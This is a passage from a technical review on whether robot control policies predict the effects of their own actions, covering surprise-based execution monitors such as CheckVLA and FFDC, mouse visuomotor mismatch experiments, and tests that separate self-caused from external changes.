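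*SteerAct* (2026) decomposes the activations into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. It selects the feature whose activity over time best distinguishes successful from failed runs, regardless of what the feature means. It then uses that feature's history to control the steering during a run.

These experiments show that the features influence the action, but not that they represent its effects. If strengthening a direction makes the arm move up faster, the simplest explanation is that the direction encodes an upward command. A feature that distinguishes success from failure might encode a prediction that the grasp will fail, or that the gripper is currently misaligned. Steering the feature could improve the robot's performance in either case.

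To find a feature for a predicted effect, an experimenter could again compare a free cup with one against a fixed block, since the same push has different results. A feature that differs between these scenes cannot represent the command. It could still represent the block, which is part of the present scene, so the experimenter would need to test several causes of the same outcome, such as a block, a heavy cup and a sticky table. A feature that responds to all of them is a better candidate for "the cup will not move". If strengthening that feature when the cup is free makes the policy push harder or choose another route, the policy may be using a predicted effect.

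### Predicted goals and predicted consequences

If editing the predicted future changes the action, the network may be using that future as a goal and working out an action to reach it. Or the future may be a consequence, the state predicted to follow from a particular action. Tang and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction as additional training objectives, and predicting goals helped more. Adding video generation, which corresponds to visual planning, to ordinary imitation raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 77.96% to 81.22%. Adding forward dynamics, which also takes the action as input, gave only a marginal gain. The best schedule reached 83.15% by training on imitation and video generation for the first 80% of the time and then adding the dynamics objectives.

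Zhou and colleagues' results for unseen tasks also suggest that the predicted future acts as a goal. Training on video of those tasks raised success from 6.25% to 69.90% when the action part had access to the predicted future. The video had no action labels, so the policy could learn from it what the tasks should look like, but not which robot commands would produce that result. The action part must have learned from other tasks how to turn predicted futures into movements.

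If the predicted future is a goal, the policy's actions may fail to reach it. *Achieve What You Imagined* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the video that a WAM generated with the video that a separate world model generated from the WAM's actions. A classifier judged whether the final frame of each showed a completed task. As fine-tuning progressed, the share of the WAM's own videos that showed success rose from 18% to 50%. Only 6% to 13% of the videos generated from its actions showed success.

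The true gap is probably smaller. The WAM chose its later actions from its own imagined frames, so it could not correct its errors as a robot with a camera can. On the physical robot, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 43.4% of trials, far more than the separate world model would suggest. Qiao and colleagues could still use the discrepancy for training. When they adjusted only the action part so that its predicted results matched the WAM's videos and a picture of the goal, success on the robot rose to 75.1%.

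*Making Foresight Actionable* (2026) likewise reports that a WAM can generate a plausible future for the task while its actions produce the wrong motion. *CtrlWAM* traces part of the mismatch to training. The usual method adds noise to a recorded action and pairs it with a noisy version of the original video, even though the altered action would have led to a different scene. The video also settles early in denoising, while the actions are still changing. In driving tests, the path implied by the generated video differed from the model's planned path by 0.538 metres on average. The paper's remedy, which includes training on simulated results of the altered actions, reduced this difference only to 0.521 metres.

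Measuring only how much the action changes does not show whether the policy treats the predicted future as a goal or as the consequence of its intended action. Suppose an experimenter edits the predicted future so that a cup on the table ends up on the floor. A policy that treats this future as a goal should push the cup off the table. A policy that treats it as a consequence, and evaluates consequences, should choose a different action to prevent the fall. Both actions differ from the original, so both would count as an effect in Tang and colleagues' measurements.

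The direction of the change is useful but not decisive evidence. A joint network learns which videos and actions go together, so an edited video may pull the action towards the one that usually accompanies it, even if the network normally derives the video from the action. Avoidance is also ambiguous, because a cup on the floor may be an unfamiliar input that makes the policy fall back on its most common movement.

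The Sokoban edits have the same ambiguity. A representation in memory of a box moving right could be the agent's intention to push it right or its prediction of what the push will do. The two are nearly the same in Sokoban, because pushing an unobstructed box to the right always moves it one square to the right. The weights that extend paths are better evidence that the agent predicts consequences, because they encode how actions change positions and where obstacles prevent this.

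An experimenter can learn more by combining the edit with the substitution of actions:

| What the policy contains | Does editing the future change the action? | Does substituting the action change the predicted future correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that guides the action | Yes | No |
| A consequence that influences the action | Yes | Yes |
| A consequence that the policy doesn't use | No | Yes |
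| A forecast unrelated to the action | No | No |

*How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) provides evidence that a WAM's future can contain information about an action's consequences. It inserted candidate actions into a model and used probes to rank them by their likely outcome. A probe of the imagined future could have succeeded by recovering the inserted action from the frames. But for one model, Cosmos Policy, the future frames still had a rank correlation of 0.11 with the outcome after removing what a probe of the action could explain. The action added only 0.02 beyond the future frames. The correlation is weak, and a probe rather than the policy ranked the actions, so the result doesn't show that the policy uses this information.

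Passing both tests doesn't prove that a policy checks the consequences of its actions. A network trained on several objectives may generate a goal when it controls the robot and a consequence when an experimenter supplies the action. To rule this out, the experimenter has to edit the future during ordinary control, after the network has formed a tentative action, and include both good and bad outcomes. A policy that evaluates consequences should keep its action when the edited outcome is good and revise it when the outcome is bad, whereas a policy that follows goals should pursue both outcomes, including the cup on the floor. Most current policies learn by imitating demonstrations, which contain few bad outcomes and no instruction to avoid them, so these policies seem more likely to follow the edited future.

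## Measuring surprise when sensory feedback is perturbed

An experimenter can test whether a policy checks its predictions against what happens by disturbing the robot's sensory feedback during a movement and measuring the surprise. The surprise is evidence of such a check only if it depends on what the robot has just done.

### Scoring a discrepancy

Suppose a model predicts a feature vector ẑ for the next camera image, and an encoder computes the vector z from the image that arrives. The discrepancy d is the distance between the two. A common choice is the cosine distance, which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Even good predictions are slightly wrong, so the experimenter compares d with the discrepancies on runs where nothing went wrong:

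surprise = (d − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the discrepancy d on those normal runs. If d is 0.30, μ is 0.10 and σ is 0.05, the surprise is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.05 = 4, so the discrepancy is four standard deviations above its mean on normal runs.

The normal runs have to involve comparable predictions, because errors grow with forecast length. A discrepancy of 0.30 may be remarkable for a one-step forecast but ordinary for an eight-step one. If eight-step forecasts normally miss by 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a discrepancy of 0.30 scores only 1. CheckVLA, an execution monitor from Liu and colleagues (July 2026), uses this formula and computes μ and σ separately for each forecast length.

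A robot also computes the score many times per episode, and an average episode in their experiments lasts 390 control steps. If each normal step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing the alarm threshold, independently of the others, 1 − 0.999³⁹⁰ = 32% of normal episodes would contain a false alarm. Liu and colleagues therefore set the threshold for whole episodes. They record the highest standardised risk in each of 400 successful runs and set the threshold at the 381st-lowest of these peaks. The peak of a new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of 20/401, just under 5%. This holds only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the 400.

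*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions of surprise and sorts them into four groups. The standardised discrepancy belongs to the group that measures the mismatch between a prediction and an observation. One of the other groups measures the probability that the environment has changed, another corrects for the observer's confidence, and the last measures how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs.

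Their framework also requires the researcher to specify the cue, which is the information the prediction is based on. The cue can be the previous observation alone or include the action. Suppose robots pushed the cup in half of the training runs, and the cup moved after almost every push and never otherwise. A model given only the previous image assigns a probability of about 0.5 to the cup staying put. A model also given the information that the robot pushed might assign 0.02. If surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, a cup that stays put after a push produces a surprise of 1 bit for the first model and 5.6 bits for the second.

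### Novelty and policy uncertainty

An observation is novel if it differs from what the system has seen before, and surprising if it differs from what the system predicted. A robot in a kitchen with strange wallpaper sees novel images, but the wallpaper stays in place, as a reasonable model would predict. A cup on a table is a familiar sight, but it is surprising if the gripper has just closed on the cup and lifted. A detector of unusual images would flag the wallpaper and miss the failed grasp.

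Policy uncertainty is the spread of the actions a policy might choose. An experimenter can estimate it by sampling several action chunks for the same image and measuring how much they differ. A policy can be uncertain even when no prediction has failed, for example because a cup has two equally good places to hold it. It can also be confident about a chunk and then drop the cup halfway through.

Liu and colleagues measured how often the two signals come apart. They took ordinary runs without injected disturbances, calibrated one threshold for the policy's uncertainty and another for CheckVLA's risk score, which builds on surprise, and sorted the episodes:

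| Policy uncertainty | Monitor's risk score | Share of episodes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 52% | 12% |
| High | Low | 14% | 18% |
| Low | High | 25% | 48% |
| High | High | 9% | 45% |

Episodes in which the policy was confident but the risk score was high contained 48.4% of all failures. Among episodes with a high risk score, the policy's uncertainty made almost no difference to the failure rate. Some of the monitor's advantage comes from timing, because the policy's uncertainty is measured when it issues an action chunk, while the monitor has seen newer images.

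### Disturbing the feedback and playing it back

The experimenter starts with a movement that has a predictable effect, such as a push that normally moves a cup 5 cm, and disturbs the feedback in a random subset of runs. The experimenter can freeze the image by repeating the last frame while the arm keeps moving, delay the images by, for example, half a second, or shift the whole picture sideways. These disturbances change only what the robot sees. Letting an object slip out of the gripper also changes the physical scene, so later images will differ even if the policy never responds to the slip.

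The experimenter can measure the response as an explicit surprise score, a change in the hidden states or a change in the actions. In simulation, they can branch from a saved state, as in tests with substituted actions, and compare the same run with and without the disturbance.

A policy that issues actions in chunks can miss a brief disturbance. CheckVLA's policy issues 50 actions at ten per second, so a one-second image freeze could begin and end between two calls. The disturbance has to last until the next call. If the image freezes while the joint sensors continue to report movement, the two inputs also put the gripper in different places. A network can detect that contradiction from its present inputs without having predicted anything, so it is safer to disturb the object and leave the robot's view of its own arm correct.

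If the image freezes and the hidden states change sharply, the network may simply respond differently to still pictures. It may instead have predicted that the motion in the video would continue, which requires no knowledge of the action. Or it may have predicted that the image would move because the robot was moving. Only the last explanation involves a violated prediction about the effects of an action.

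The playback control separates action-effect prediction from purely visual explanations of the response. The experimenter records the images from the disturbed run, including the freeze, and replays them to the system when its actions are not producing them. The still picture and the abrupt stop are unchanged, so a purely visual response should be too. Any part of the response that disappears during playback depended on the link between action and image.

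### The dispute over the mouse experiments

The experiment comes from a 2012 neuroscience paper by Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener, *Sensorimotor mismatch signals in primary visual cortex of the behaving mouse*. A mouse with its head held in place runs through a virtual tunnel in closed loop, meaning that its running speed controls how fast the scenery moves past. At random moments the scenery stops for a second while the mouse keeps running. Some neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process vision, respond strongly to the halt. When the researchers played the same halt back to a stationary mouse, the responses were smaller.

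According to the review *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry*, the activity of these neurons also scales with how far the expected speed exceeds the visible speed. If running excites a neuron and visual motion inhibits it, the two inputs cancel during normal running, but the excitation remains when the scenery stops while the animal keeps running. The neuron would then compute a prediction error, much as the fly's nervous system does in the efference-copy account.

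Muzzu and Saleem (2021), in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, objected that playback to a stationary mouse removes running as well as the mouse's control over the scenery, and running amplifies visual responses in this part of the brain. Suppose a neuron prefers still images and, while the mouse is stationary, fires 2 extra spikes per second when the scenery stops. If running doubles its responses, it fires 4 extra spikes per second when the mouse is running. The neuron doesn't compare its input with a prediction, yet its response to the halt is twice as strong during running, which was one of the criteria for a mismatch neuron.

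They tested the idea with striped patterns that drifted at a constant speed whatever the mouse did. In a random 25% of trials, the stripes stopped for a second. Of 1,019 recorded neurons, 615 responded reliably to the stop, 345 of them by firing more, and the responses were stronger while the mouse ran. By the earlier criteria, 13% of the neurons would have counted as mismatch neurons, although the mice had never controlled the stripes. Earlier studies had reported that 5% to 39% of neurons were mismatch neurons.

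Two further results fit visual tuning better than prediction. A running mouse should expect scenery to move from front to back, but the responses were about equally strong for all eight directions of movement. And in a smaller set of neurons tested at different speeds, those that fired more at the stop mostly preferred stationary patterns anyway. Muzzu and Saleem did not run a closed-loop condition, so the experiment could not show how the same neurons would have responded in one.

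Vasilevskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Locomotion-induced gain of visual responses cannot explain visuomotor mismatch responses*, made this their main criticism. Keller, whose 2012 study was under dispute, was one of the group. They reanalysed recordings from 7,094 neurons and compared three kinds of halt: in closed loop while the mouse ran (CR), in playback while it ran (OR), and in playback while it stood still (OS). The comparison separates two effects:

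effect of coupling = CR − OR

effect of running = OR − OS

The original comparison, CR − OS, is the sum of the two. If the responses were 5, 2 and 1, the difference would be 4, and running alone would account for 1 of that.

The mice had grown up in the dark, apart from a few sessions in virtual reality. Mice whose running had controlled the scenery in those sessions responded much more strongly to halts in closed loop than to halts in playback while they ran, whereas in mice whose running had never controlled it, the two responses were indistinguishable. Visual tuning and amplification by running cannot easily explain this difference, because both groups saw the same halts while running. The first group responded as if they had learned how running affects the scenery.

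Muzzu and Saleem accepted this as convincing at the population level. But in their reply, *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex* (2023), they pointed out that the old comparison would have shown a mismatch signal even in the mice without that experience, since CR still exceeded OS. They proposed defining the signal as CR − OR instead. The reanalysis had also not classified individual neurons by this measure, and nobody yet knew how many true mismatch neurons a normally raised mouse has. Hoffmann (2024) writes that the mechanism behind the response is still debated.

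One possible weakness is that the playback session always followed the closed-loop session. Responses to playback halts during running shrank as the playback session went on. The mice may have learned that their running no longer affected the feedback, or they may have grown used to the halts. Either would exaggerate the difference between the conditions. Habituation alone does not explain why mice without the coupling experience showed no such difference.

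The same issue has come up in a study of people, Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller's *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects* (2026). Participants walked in virtual reality while scalp electrodes recorded activity over the visual cortex, and the display occasionally froze as they kept walking. According to a reviewer's summary, there was a response in this active condition and none in the passive one, with no significant slowing that could explain the difference. A reviewer of an earlier version, *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses in occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, suggested that participants might have learned when the freezes came, and proposed playing back another person's recording and varying the order of the conditions. Both precautions are easy to take in a robot experiment, where the experimenter can also reset the policy's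 memory between conditions.

A disturbance might also trigger general alertness, which would appear in many brain areas at once. *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex* found no measurable population response to the visual halts in the auditory cortex, either in closed loop or in playback. The equivalent check in a policy is to record many layers and see whether the response is limited to a few of them or appears in all of them, as it would if the image were merely unfamiliar.

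### How CheckVLA detects a failed action

Machine learning has a close equivalent to the mice whose running never controlled the scenery. An engineer can train a predictor on real images paired with actions from other moments, so that it sees the usual images and actions but cannot learn how they are related. Liu and colleagues trained such a predictor as a control for CheckVLA.

CheckVLA is a monitor that runs alongside a VLA based on π0.5. Without it, the robot would carry out 50 actions over five seconds before the policy received another image. A separate encoder, V-JEPA 2-AC, turns each new camera image into features. A world model takes the latest features, the remaining actions and the joint positions those actions should produce, and predicts the features up to eight steps ahead. When the next image arrives, the monitor computes the standardised discrepancy between the predicted and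 observed features.

Contact and brief occlusions produce large discrepancies in normal runs, so a single large discrepancy doesn't trigger an alarm. Instead, a small network called the risk head takes the last 32 steps as input and outputs a risk between 0 and 1, which rises when discrepancies persist or grow. When the risk crosses the threshold, the system calls the policy again and replaces the remaining actions in the chunk. The call typically takes 286 milliseconds, during which the robot performs three more of the old actions.

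Liu and colleagues tested it on 12 multi-step household tasks in a simulator, RoboCasa365. In 1,080 episodes they knocked objects or the robot's base, briefly offset its joints, or moved an object. An alarm counted as timely only if it came after the disturbance began and early enough for some tested repair to save the episode. They calibrated every detector to raise a false alarm in 5% of undisturbed successful episodes, and replayed the same recorded runs to each one:

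| Detector | Measured false alarms | Failures caught in time |
|---|---|---|
| CheckVLA | 4.8% | 77.9% |
| Predictor without action input | 5.3% | 48.6% |
| Predictor trained on shuffled actions | 5.1% | 37.9% |
| Disagreement among the policy's sampled actions | 4.9% | 64.8% |
| Probe on the policy's features | 5.1% | 68.6% |

Knowing the action clearly helps to recognise that something has gone wrong. The predictor without actions is a fairer control than the one trained on shuffled actions. The shuffled-action predictor could in principle have learned to ignore the actions and matched the predictor without them, so its lower score probably reflects some harm from the misleading input. The gap of 29.3 points over the predictor without actions does not come from surprise alone, because the risk head learned from labelled failures and disturbances. Timely detection fell to 66.1% when Liu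 and colleagues replaced the risk head's view over time with an instantaneous score.

The risk head might also have memorised what these disturbances look like. To check this, the researchers left one type of disturbance out of the training data for both the world model and the risk head. Timely detection of the omitted type fell by 7.5 to 9.6 points, to around 70%, so most of the ability carried over to unfamiliar disturbances. They also tested whether the monitor mistakes novelty for failure, using harmless changes such as small camera movements, brief occlusions, altered backgrounds and slight displacements that corrected themselves. The monitor intervened unnecessarily in 6.5% of these episodes, compared with 14.8% for a version whose risk head had not seen harmless changes in training. The discrepancy therefore does respond to novelty, but training the risk head on harmless changes suppresses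 much of that response.

### Four substituted actions

Action input during training could improve a monitor even if its world model doesn't predict the right consequence for each action. To examine this directly, Liu and colleagues froze the world model and restored saved simulator states. From each state they ran the original action sequence and up to four substitutes. One shifted the actions in time within the chunk, and another swapped the gripper's open and close commands. The other two replaced either the base movements or the arm and gripper movements with ones from the same phase of a task.

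For each pair of sequences they had two predicted futures and two real ones. Let D(a, b) be the distance between the predicted future for action a and the real future of action b. The model passes if the matching pairs fit better in total than the crossed ones:

D(0, 0) + D(v, v) < D(0, v) + D(v, 0)

Here 0 is the original action and v is the substitute. A model that ignores the action predicts the same future for both actions, so the two sides are equal. Random guessing would pass half the time. The frozen model passed 79.5% of 2,572 comparisons, ranging from 74.8% for the flipped gripper to 82.1% for the replaced base movements.

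The test is less strict about the size of a predicted movement than about its direction. For example, if the cup stays put after the original action and moves 5 cm after the substitute, a model that predicts 0 and 1 cm passes despite predicting only a fifth of the movement. The matching distances add up to 0 + 4 = 4 cm and the crossed ones to 5 + 1 = 6 cm. CheckVLA reports a distance of 0.233 between its model's predictions for two actions and 0.262 between the real futures, which suggests that the model does much better than this on average.

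The comparison uses features pooled over the whole image, so, as in the driving tests, a model could do well by predicting only how the view changes when the robot moves. Replacing the base movement changes the entire view of any camera mounted on the robot, and this produced the highest score. The lowest score came from flipping the gripper, which mostly affects a small part of the scene, including the object. Liu and colleagues also note that the predicted joint positions carry information about the action, and that their audit doesn't separate the influence of these positions from that of the action input.

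Better timing of the policy calls also improved the robot's performance. On RoboCasa365, CheckVLA succeeded in 36.1% of trials, compared with 27.6% for a policy that replanned at fixed intervals with almost the same number of calls. Replacing the fixed intervals with the monitor's alarms accounts for 3.9 percentage points of the 8.5-point gain, and the rest comes from changes to the repair method and a memory of past frames.

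### Comparing an imagined future with the one that arrives

A WAM already predicts the future, so a monitor can use its predictions without a separate world model. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) builds such a monitor, FFDC, for a WAM named Motus. At each call, Motus produces up to 64 actions and compressed images of what should happen. At each check, which takes 0.015 seconds, the monitor receives the newest real image, the predicted images around that moment, the remaining actions and features representing the instruction. It outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and the robot calls Motus again if the confidence falls below 0.5.

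Wang and colleagues ran 100 trials of each of 50 simulated tasks from RoboTwin. They also tried simpler gates based on the cosine similarity between imagined and real images, which come closest to measuring surprise alone:

| Method | Success, clean scenes | Success, randomised scenes | Calls per trial, randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 16 actions per call | 87.66% | 85.66% | 5.47 |
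| Long-horizon model, 64 actions per call, no check | 87.46% | 87.40% | 1.68 |
| Cosine gate on compressed images | 85.76% | 85.44% | 1.77 |
| Cosine gate on pixels | 86.72% | 85.10% | 2.03 |
| FFDC verifier | 88.90% | 88.20% | 1.69 |

Most of the reduction in calls comes from the long-horizon model, not from checking its predictions. The verifier raised the success rate by 1.44 points in clean scenes and 0.80 in randomised ones. With 5,000 independent trials per method, the standard error of each difference is about 0.65 points, so the gain in clean scenes is more convincing. The verifier helped more on a physical two-armed robot, where Wang and colleagues report that average success over six tasks was 13.33% higher than with fixed chunks of 64 actions, with 2.33 seconds of extra time.

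The cosine gates did worse than no check. An imagined image can differ from the real one in ways that don't matter, and a gripper a few millimetres out of place may barely change the image even though the grasp will fail. The verifier can do better because it receives more information, but the extra information also makes it harder to interpret. Its training examples of bad plans included action sequences corrupted by swapping steps, flipping the gripper command or adding noise. It could therefore give a low score because the remaining actions look wrong for the current image, without using the imagined past. An experimenter could test this by replacing only the stored images with those from another run and measuring how much the score changes.

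A mismatch between the imagined and real futures means that the robot missed its target if the imagined future is a goal, or that a prediction failed if it is the predicted result of the chosen actions. Qiao and colleagues' results imply that the two can also diverge when nothing disturbs the robot.

### Testing the policy's own surprise

The discrepancy in CheckVLA depends only on the images, the actions and the joint positions. If a hand-written script sent the same commands and the cameras returned the same images, the monitor would compute the same surprise. The score therefore reveals nothing about what the policy expected. In Wang and colleagues' system the expectation does come from the policy, but the comparison happens elsewhere:

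| System | What makes the prediction | What stores it | What compares it with the new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckVLA | Separate world model | Monitor | Monitor |
| WAM with FFDC | The policy | Software outside the network | Separately trained verifier |
| Policy with surprise of its own | The policy | The policy's memory | The policy's later computation |

A researcher could count the verifier as part of the policy, in which case the combined system does check its predictions.

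The network itself can show surprise only if it carries information from one call to the next. Without memory, its responses in playback and in closed loop would match, apart from random noise. CheckVLA's policy has a memory, but it stores features of up to eight past frames, not predictions or commands. Such a policy would have to infer its past commands from those frames. A recurrent network, or one that receives its previous commands as input, is a better candidate.

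If a policy has memory, its hidden states after a push will differ from those after the null action simply because the memory holds a trace of the push. A difference between closed loop and playback is then not enough to show surprise. The experimenter needs to pair each action with each outcome. In a simulator, they can start from one state, let the policy push or do nothing, and then move the cup or hold it in place regardless of the action. The arm should return to the same pose before the next policy call so that the images differ only in the position of the cup.

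A policy that compares the outcome with what its action should have caused would respond differently from one that has a preference for still cups and responds twice as strongly after acting, like the neurons in Muzzu and Saleem's objection:

| Action | Next image | Response to a violated expectation | Response from a preference for still cups, doubled by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Cup has moved 5 cm | 0 | 0 |
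| Push | Cup has not moved | 1 | 2 |
| Null action | Cup has moved 5 cm | 1 | 0 |
| Null action | Cup has not moved | 0 | 1 |

Both policies respond more to a still cup after a push than after the null action, so that comparison can't tell them apart. When the robot does nothing, the policy that predicts the effects of its actions should respond more if the cup moves, whereas the policy biased toward still cups responds more if it doesn't.

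A real policy has no single number labelled "surprise", so the experimenter would have to train a probe to find one in the hidden states. A nonlinear probe could read the action and the outcome separately and do the comparison itself. A linear probe cannot, if the network merely stores the two side by side. Let a be 1 after a push and 0 otherwise, and let m be 1 if the cup moved. A linear probe computes

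s = w₁a + w₂m + b

and should give a positive s for the two surprising cases and a negative s for the two expected ones. For the surprising cases (a = 1, m = 0 and a = 0, m = 1), the scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b. For the expected cases (a = m = 1 and a = m = 0), they add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b as well. One sum would have to be positive and the other negative, which is impossible. If a linear probe succeeds, the network must have combined the action and the outcome in some way.

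Large networks also combine unrelated inputs, so this probe needs a control task too, such as detecting that "the robot pushed and the lamp is off, or it did nothing and the lamp is on". The result suggests that the policy computes the real mismatch for a reason only if the probe detects it clearly better than it does the control task. The probe's output should also grow with the size of the error, as the activity of the mouse neurons does. A push that moves the cup 4 cm instead of 5 should produce less surprise than one that doesn't move it.

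Neither CheckVLA nor FFDC was designed to answer this question. The closest experiment is Liu and colleagues' probe on the policy's features, a small classifier trained to predict failures while the policy stayed frozen. It caught 68.6% of failures in time when it ran only at the policy's normal calls. Running the policy again on every new image raised this to 73.1%, but required 382 extra policy evaluations per episode. The policy's features thus contain a good deal of information about coming failures. But a dropped object is visible in the image, and the classifier learned from examples of failure, so it could succeed even if the policy had predicted nothing. Liu and colleagues did not replay the same images with a different action history, which would distinguish prediction by the policy from recognition of visible failures.

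## Testing whether a policy separates its own effects from external changes

A policy may detect that an outcome was unexpected without information about its cause. If a cup slides 5 cm to the right, the robot may have pushed it or a conveyor belt may have carried it. In a matched-cause test, the experimenter produces both cases with the same camera images and checks whether the policy's hidden states or behaviour differ. This test can be used even when the policy correctly predicted the result of the push, whereas a test of surprise requires a failed prediction.

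Physiologists have made a similar comparison in animals. Wilkins and Stathis describe a study of an ape restrained on a rotating platform with some freedom to move its head. Neurons in its vestibular system, which senses head movement, responded differently to the ape's own head turns than to turns imposed by the platform. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, faults in such processes may contribute to disorders in which people misjudge whether they caused an event. Experimenters can test a robot the same way by having its motors turn the wrist in one run and an outside force turn it by the same amount in another.

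### Matching the images and removing other clues

Matching observations between the two runs is easiest in a simulator. In one run, the robot pushes the cup, and the experimenter records the pose of the arm and every object in each frame. In the other, the motors receive the null action while the simulator moves the arm and the cup through the recorded poses. The cameras and joint sensors then return the same images and positions in both runs, although an outside force moved the arm in the second.

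Moving only the cup would be simpler, but a classifier could then identify the cause from a single frame, because the gripper would be against the cup during a push and the arm would be somewhere else during an external movement. Timing can also reveal the cause, because a push usually follows a reach, while an external movement could come at any moment. To check for these leaks, the experimenter can train a classifier to predict the cause from the images, joint positions and elapsed time. If the two causes are equally common and there are no leaks, the classifier should be right only half the time.

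Experiments on living subjects can have similar leaks. Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner (2019), in *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures*, describe a study of rooting, the reflex by which a baby responds to a touch on the cheek. Newborns and four-week-old babies rooted almost three times as often when someone else touched them as when they touched themselves. But a baby who touches its own cheek also feels the contact in its hand, so it could distinguish the two cases without predicting anything.

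Once the images match, many policies cannot pass the test. A policy without memory fails for the same reason that it cannot show surprise, and adding a memory of past images does not help. Let h(t) be the hidden state, including any memory, after the image at step t:

h(t) = F(h(t−1), image(t), instruction)

If two runs start from the same hidden state and have the same images and instruction, the policy computes the same later hidden states and actions in both. It therefore cannot output a push in one run and no movement in the other. The experimenter can block the motor command in one run, but this does not change the network's hidden states. To tell its own effects from external changes, the policy needs another source of information, such as an input that records which commands the robot executed.

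If a policy's input reveals the robot's commands, a probe could identify the cause of a movement just by reading whether the robot commanded a push. The experimenter therefore needs cases in which the command alone doesn't determine the cause. One option is to lock the arm with a brake in some runs, so that the robot commands a push and nothing moves. A probe that reads only the command would then wrongly report a self-caused movement.

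Even with this control, a linear probe can detect "push commanded and cup moved" by adding the two signals and applying a threshold, so the policy need not have combined them. A stricter design uses a lever that the robot operates outside the view of its cameras. The cameras show two trays sliding back and forth, one driven by the lever and the other repeating a movement recorded in a different episode. The experimenter varies which tray the lever drives. The connected tray can't be identified from the images or the commands alone, only by checking which tray's movements match the commands. As in the test for surprise, a linear probe cannot make that comparison itself, so if it succeeds, the policy has probably related its commands to the movements that followed.

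### Learning what happens when the robot does nothing

Wilkins and Stathis's algorithm learns to estimate the self-caused effect of an action, relative to the null action, with a single network f. The network takes an observation x and an action a and predicts how the observation will change. After each action, the program does the following:

1. It measures the total change, δ = x′ − x, where x′ is the new observation.
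2. It estimates the external change as f(x, ∅), the prediction for the null action.
3. It estimates the self-caused effect as f(x, a) − f(x, ∅).
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the sum of the two estimates and δ.

The two f(x, ∅) terms cancel in the sum, leaving f(x, a), so the network trains as an ordinary predictor of the total change. Running it again with the null action separates the action's effect from external changes. In the conveyor example, a well-trained network predicts 5 cm for the push and 3 cm for the null action.

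The estimate for the null action can be accurate only if the agent has sometimes done nothing in similar situations. Wilkins and Stathis explain that the model extrapolates from those moments. Robot demonstrations contain few such moments because operators seldom hold a robot still beside a moving belt to record what happens.

The method also relies on parallel trends, the assumption that the action doesn't alter the external change. This fails when the surroundings react to the robot. Suppose the belt has a safety sensor that stops it when an arm comes near. If the robot does nothing, the belt carries the cup 3 cm. If the robot reaches out, the belt stops and the gripper nudges the cup 1 cm. The algorithm estimates an external change of 3 cm and a self-caused effect of 1 − 3 = −2 cm. The −2 cm is the correct difference between reaching and doing nothing, but the 3 cm is wrong for the reach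 because the belt had stopped. The assumption will often fail around people too, because they also react to robots, for example by holding a cup out to an approaching gripper.

The algorithm also assumes that the agent chooses its action using only the current observation, and a policy with memory can break this assumption. Suppose a single image doesn't show whether the belt is running, but the robot remembers this from earlier images. It pushes the cup when the belt is on and does nothing when it is off. The cup moves 5 cm after every push and stays still after every null action, so the algorithm attributes all 5 cm to the push, although the belt caused 3 cm of the movement. The algorithm also assumes that an action's effect stays constant over time, which would be false if the gripper's pads wore smooth.

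Wilkins and Stathis tested the algorithm in three simulated environments. In Cartpole, a cart moves along a line to balance a pole, and the agent can push the cart left, push it right or do nothing. The network correctly separated the effect of the push from that of gravity, which the two-legged robot's forward model had failed to do. The definition of an effect covers only one step, so if the cart is still rolling from an earlier push, that motion counts as external change. Wilkins and Stathis leave longer-lasting effects to future work.

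In Freeway, an Atari game, the agent steers a chicken across a road full of cars and receives images as input. The estimate of the agent's own effect contained the chicken's movement, and the estimate of external change contained the cars' movement. Wilkins and Stathis caution that the agent does not recognise the chicken as its body. The chicken stands out because the agent's actions change only that part of the image.

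The Artificial Ape environment imitates the animal study. The agent can turn its view left or right in a room of moving cubes. In one experiment, the network separated the shift in view from the movement of the cubes. In another, the agent stood on a platform that turned at random, so the agent's action and the platform's rotation both caused the same kind of shift across the whole view. When the two turned in opposite directions, the view barely changed, but the network still estimated how much each contributed.

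The platform experiment is the closest to a matched-cause test, but the platform's colour indicated which way it would turn next. This made the problem easier because the network could forecast the external change, whereas a robot often has to infer it afterwards. In the procedure *WhatIf* describes, the model infers the hidden circumstances from what happened, replaces only the action, and predicts again under the same circumstances. Suppose a belt usually carries a cup 3 cm, but this time it runs faster and carries the cup 4 cm. A push adds 2 cm, so the cup moves 6 cm. Subtracting the usual 3 cm would attribute 3 cm to the push. A model that has learned the effects of pushes can infer that the belt moved the cup 4 cm and correctly attribute 2 cm to the push.

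Wilkins and Stathis also point to a case that people get wrong. The world seems to stay still when the eye muscles move the eye, but it seems to move when someone gently presses on their own eye. The brain treats this self-caused change as external because the cause is unusual. Similarly, a policy might correctly separate its own effects from external changes during ordinary arm movements but fail when the robot bumps the table its camera stands on.

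### Robots that recognise their own movements

Roboticists have built systems that distinguish their own movements from those of others. In *A Deep Convolutional Neural Network Model for Sense of Agency* (2018), Lang, Schillaci and Hafner trained a forward model for NAO, a small humanoid robot. NAO made 500 random movements with four joints of its left arm in front of a blue background, while its forehead camera recorded 30 frames a second. The network learned to predict each image from the previous joint positions and the change in them.

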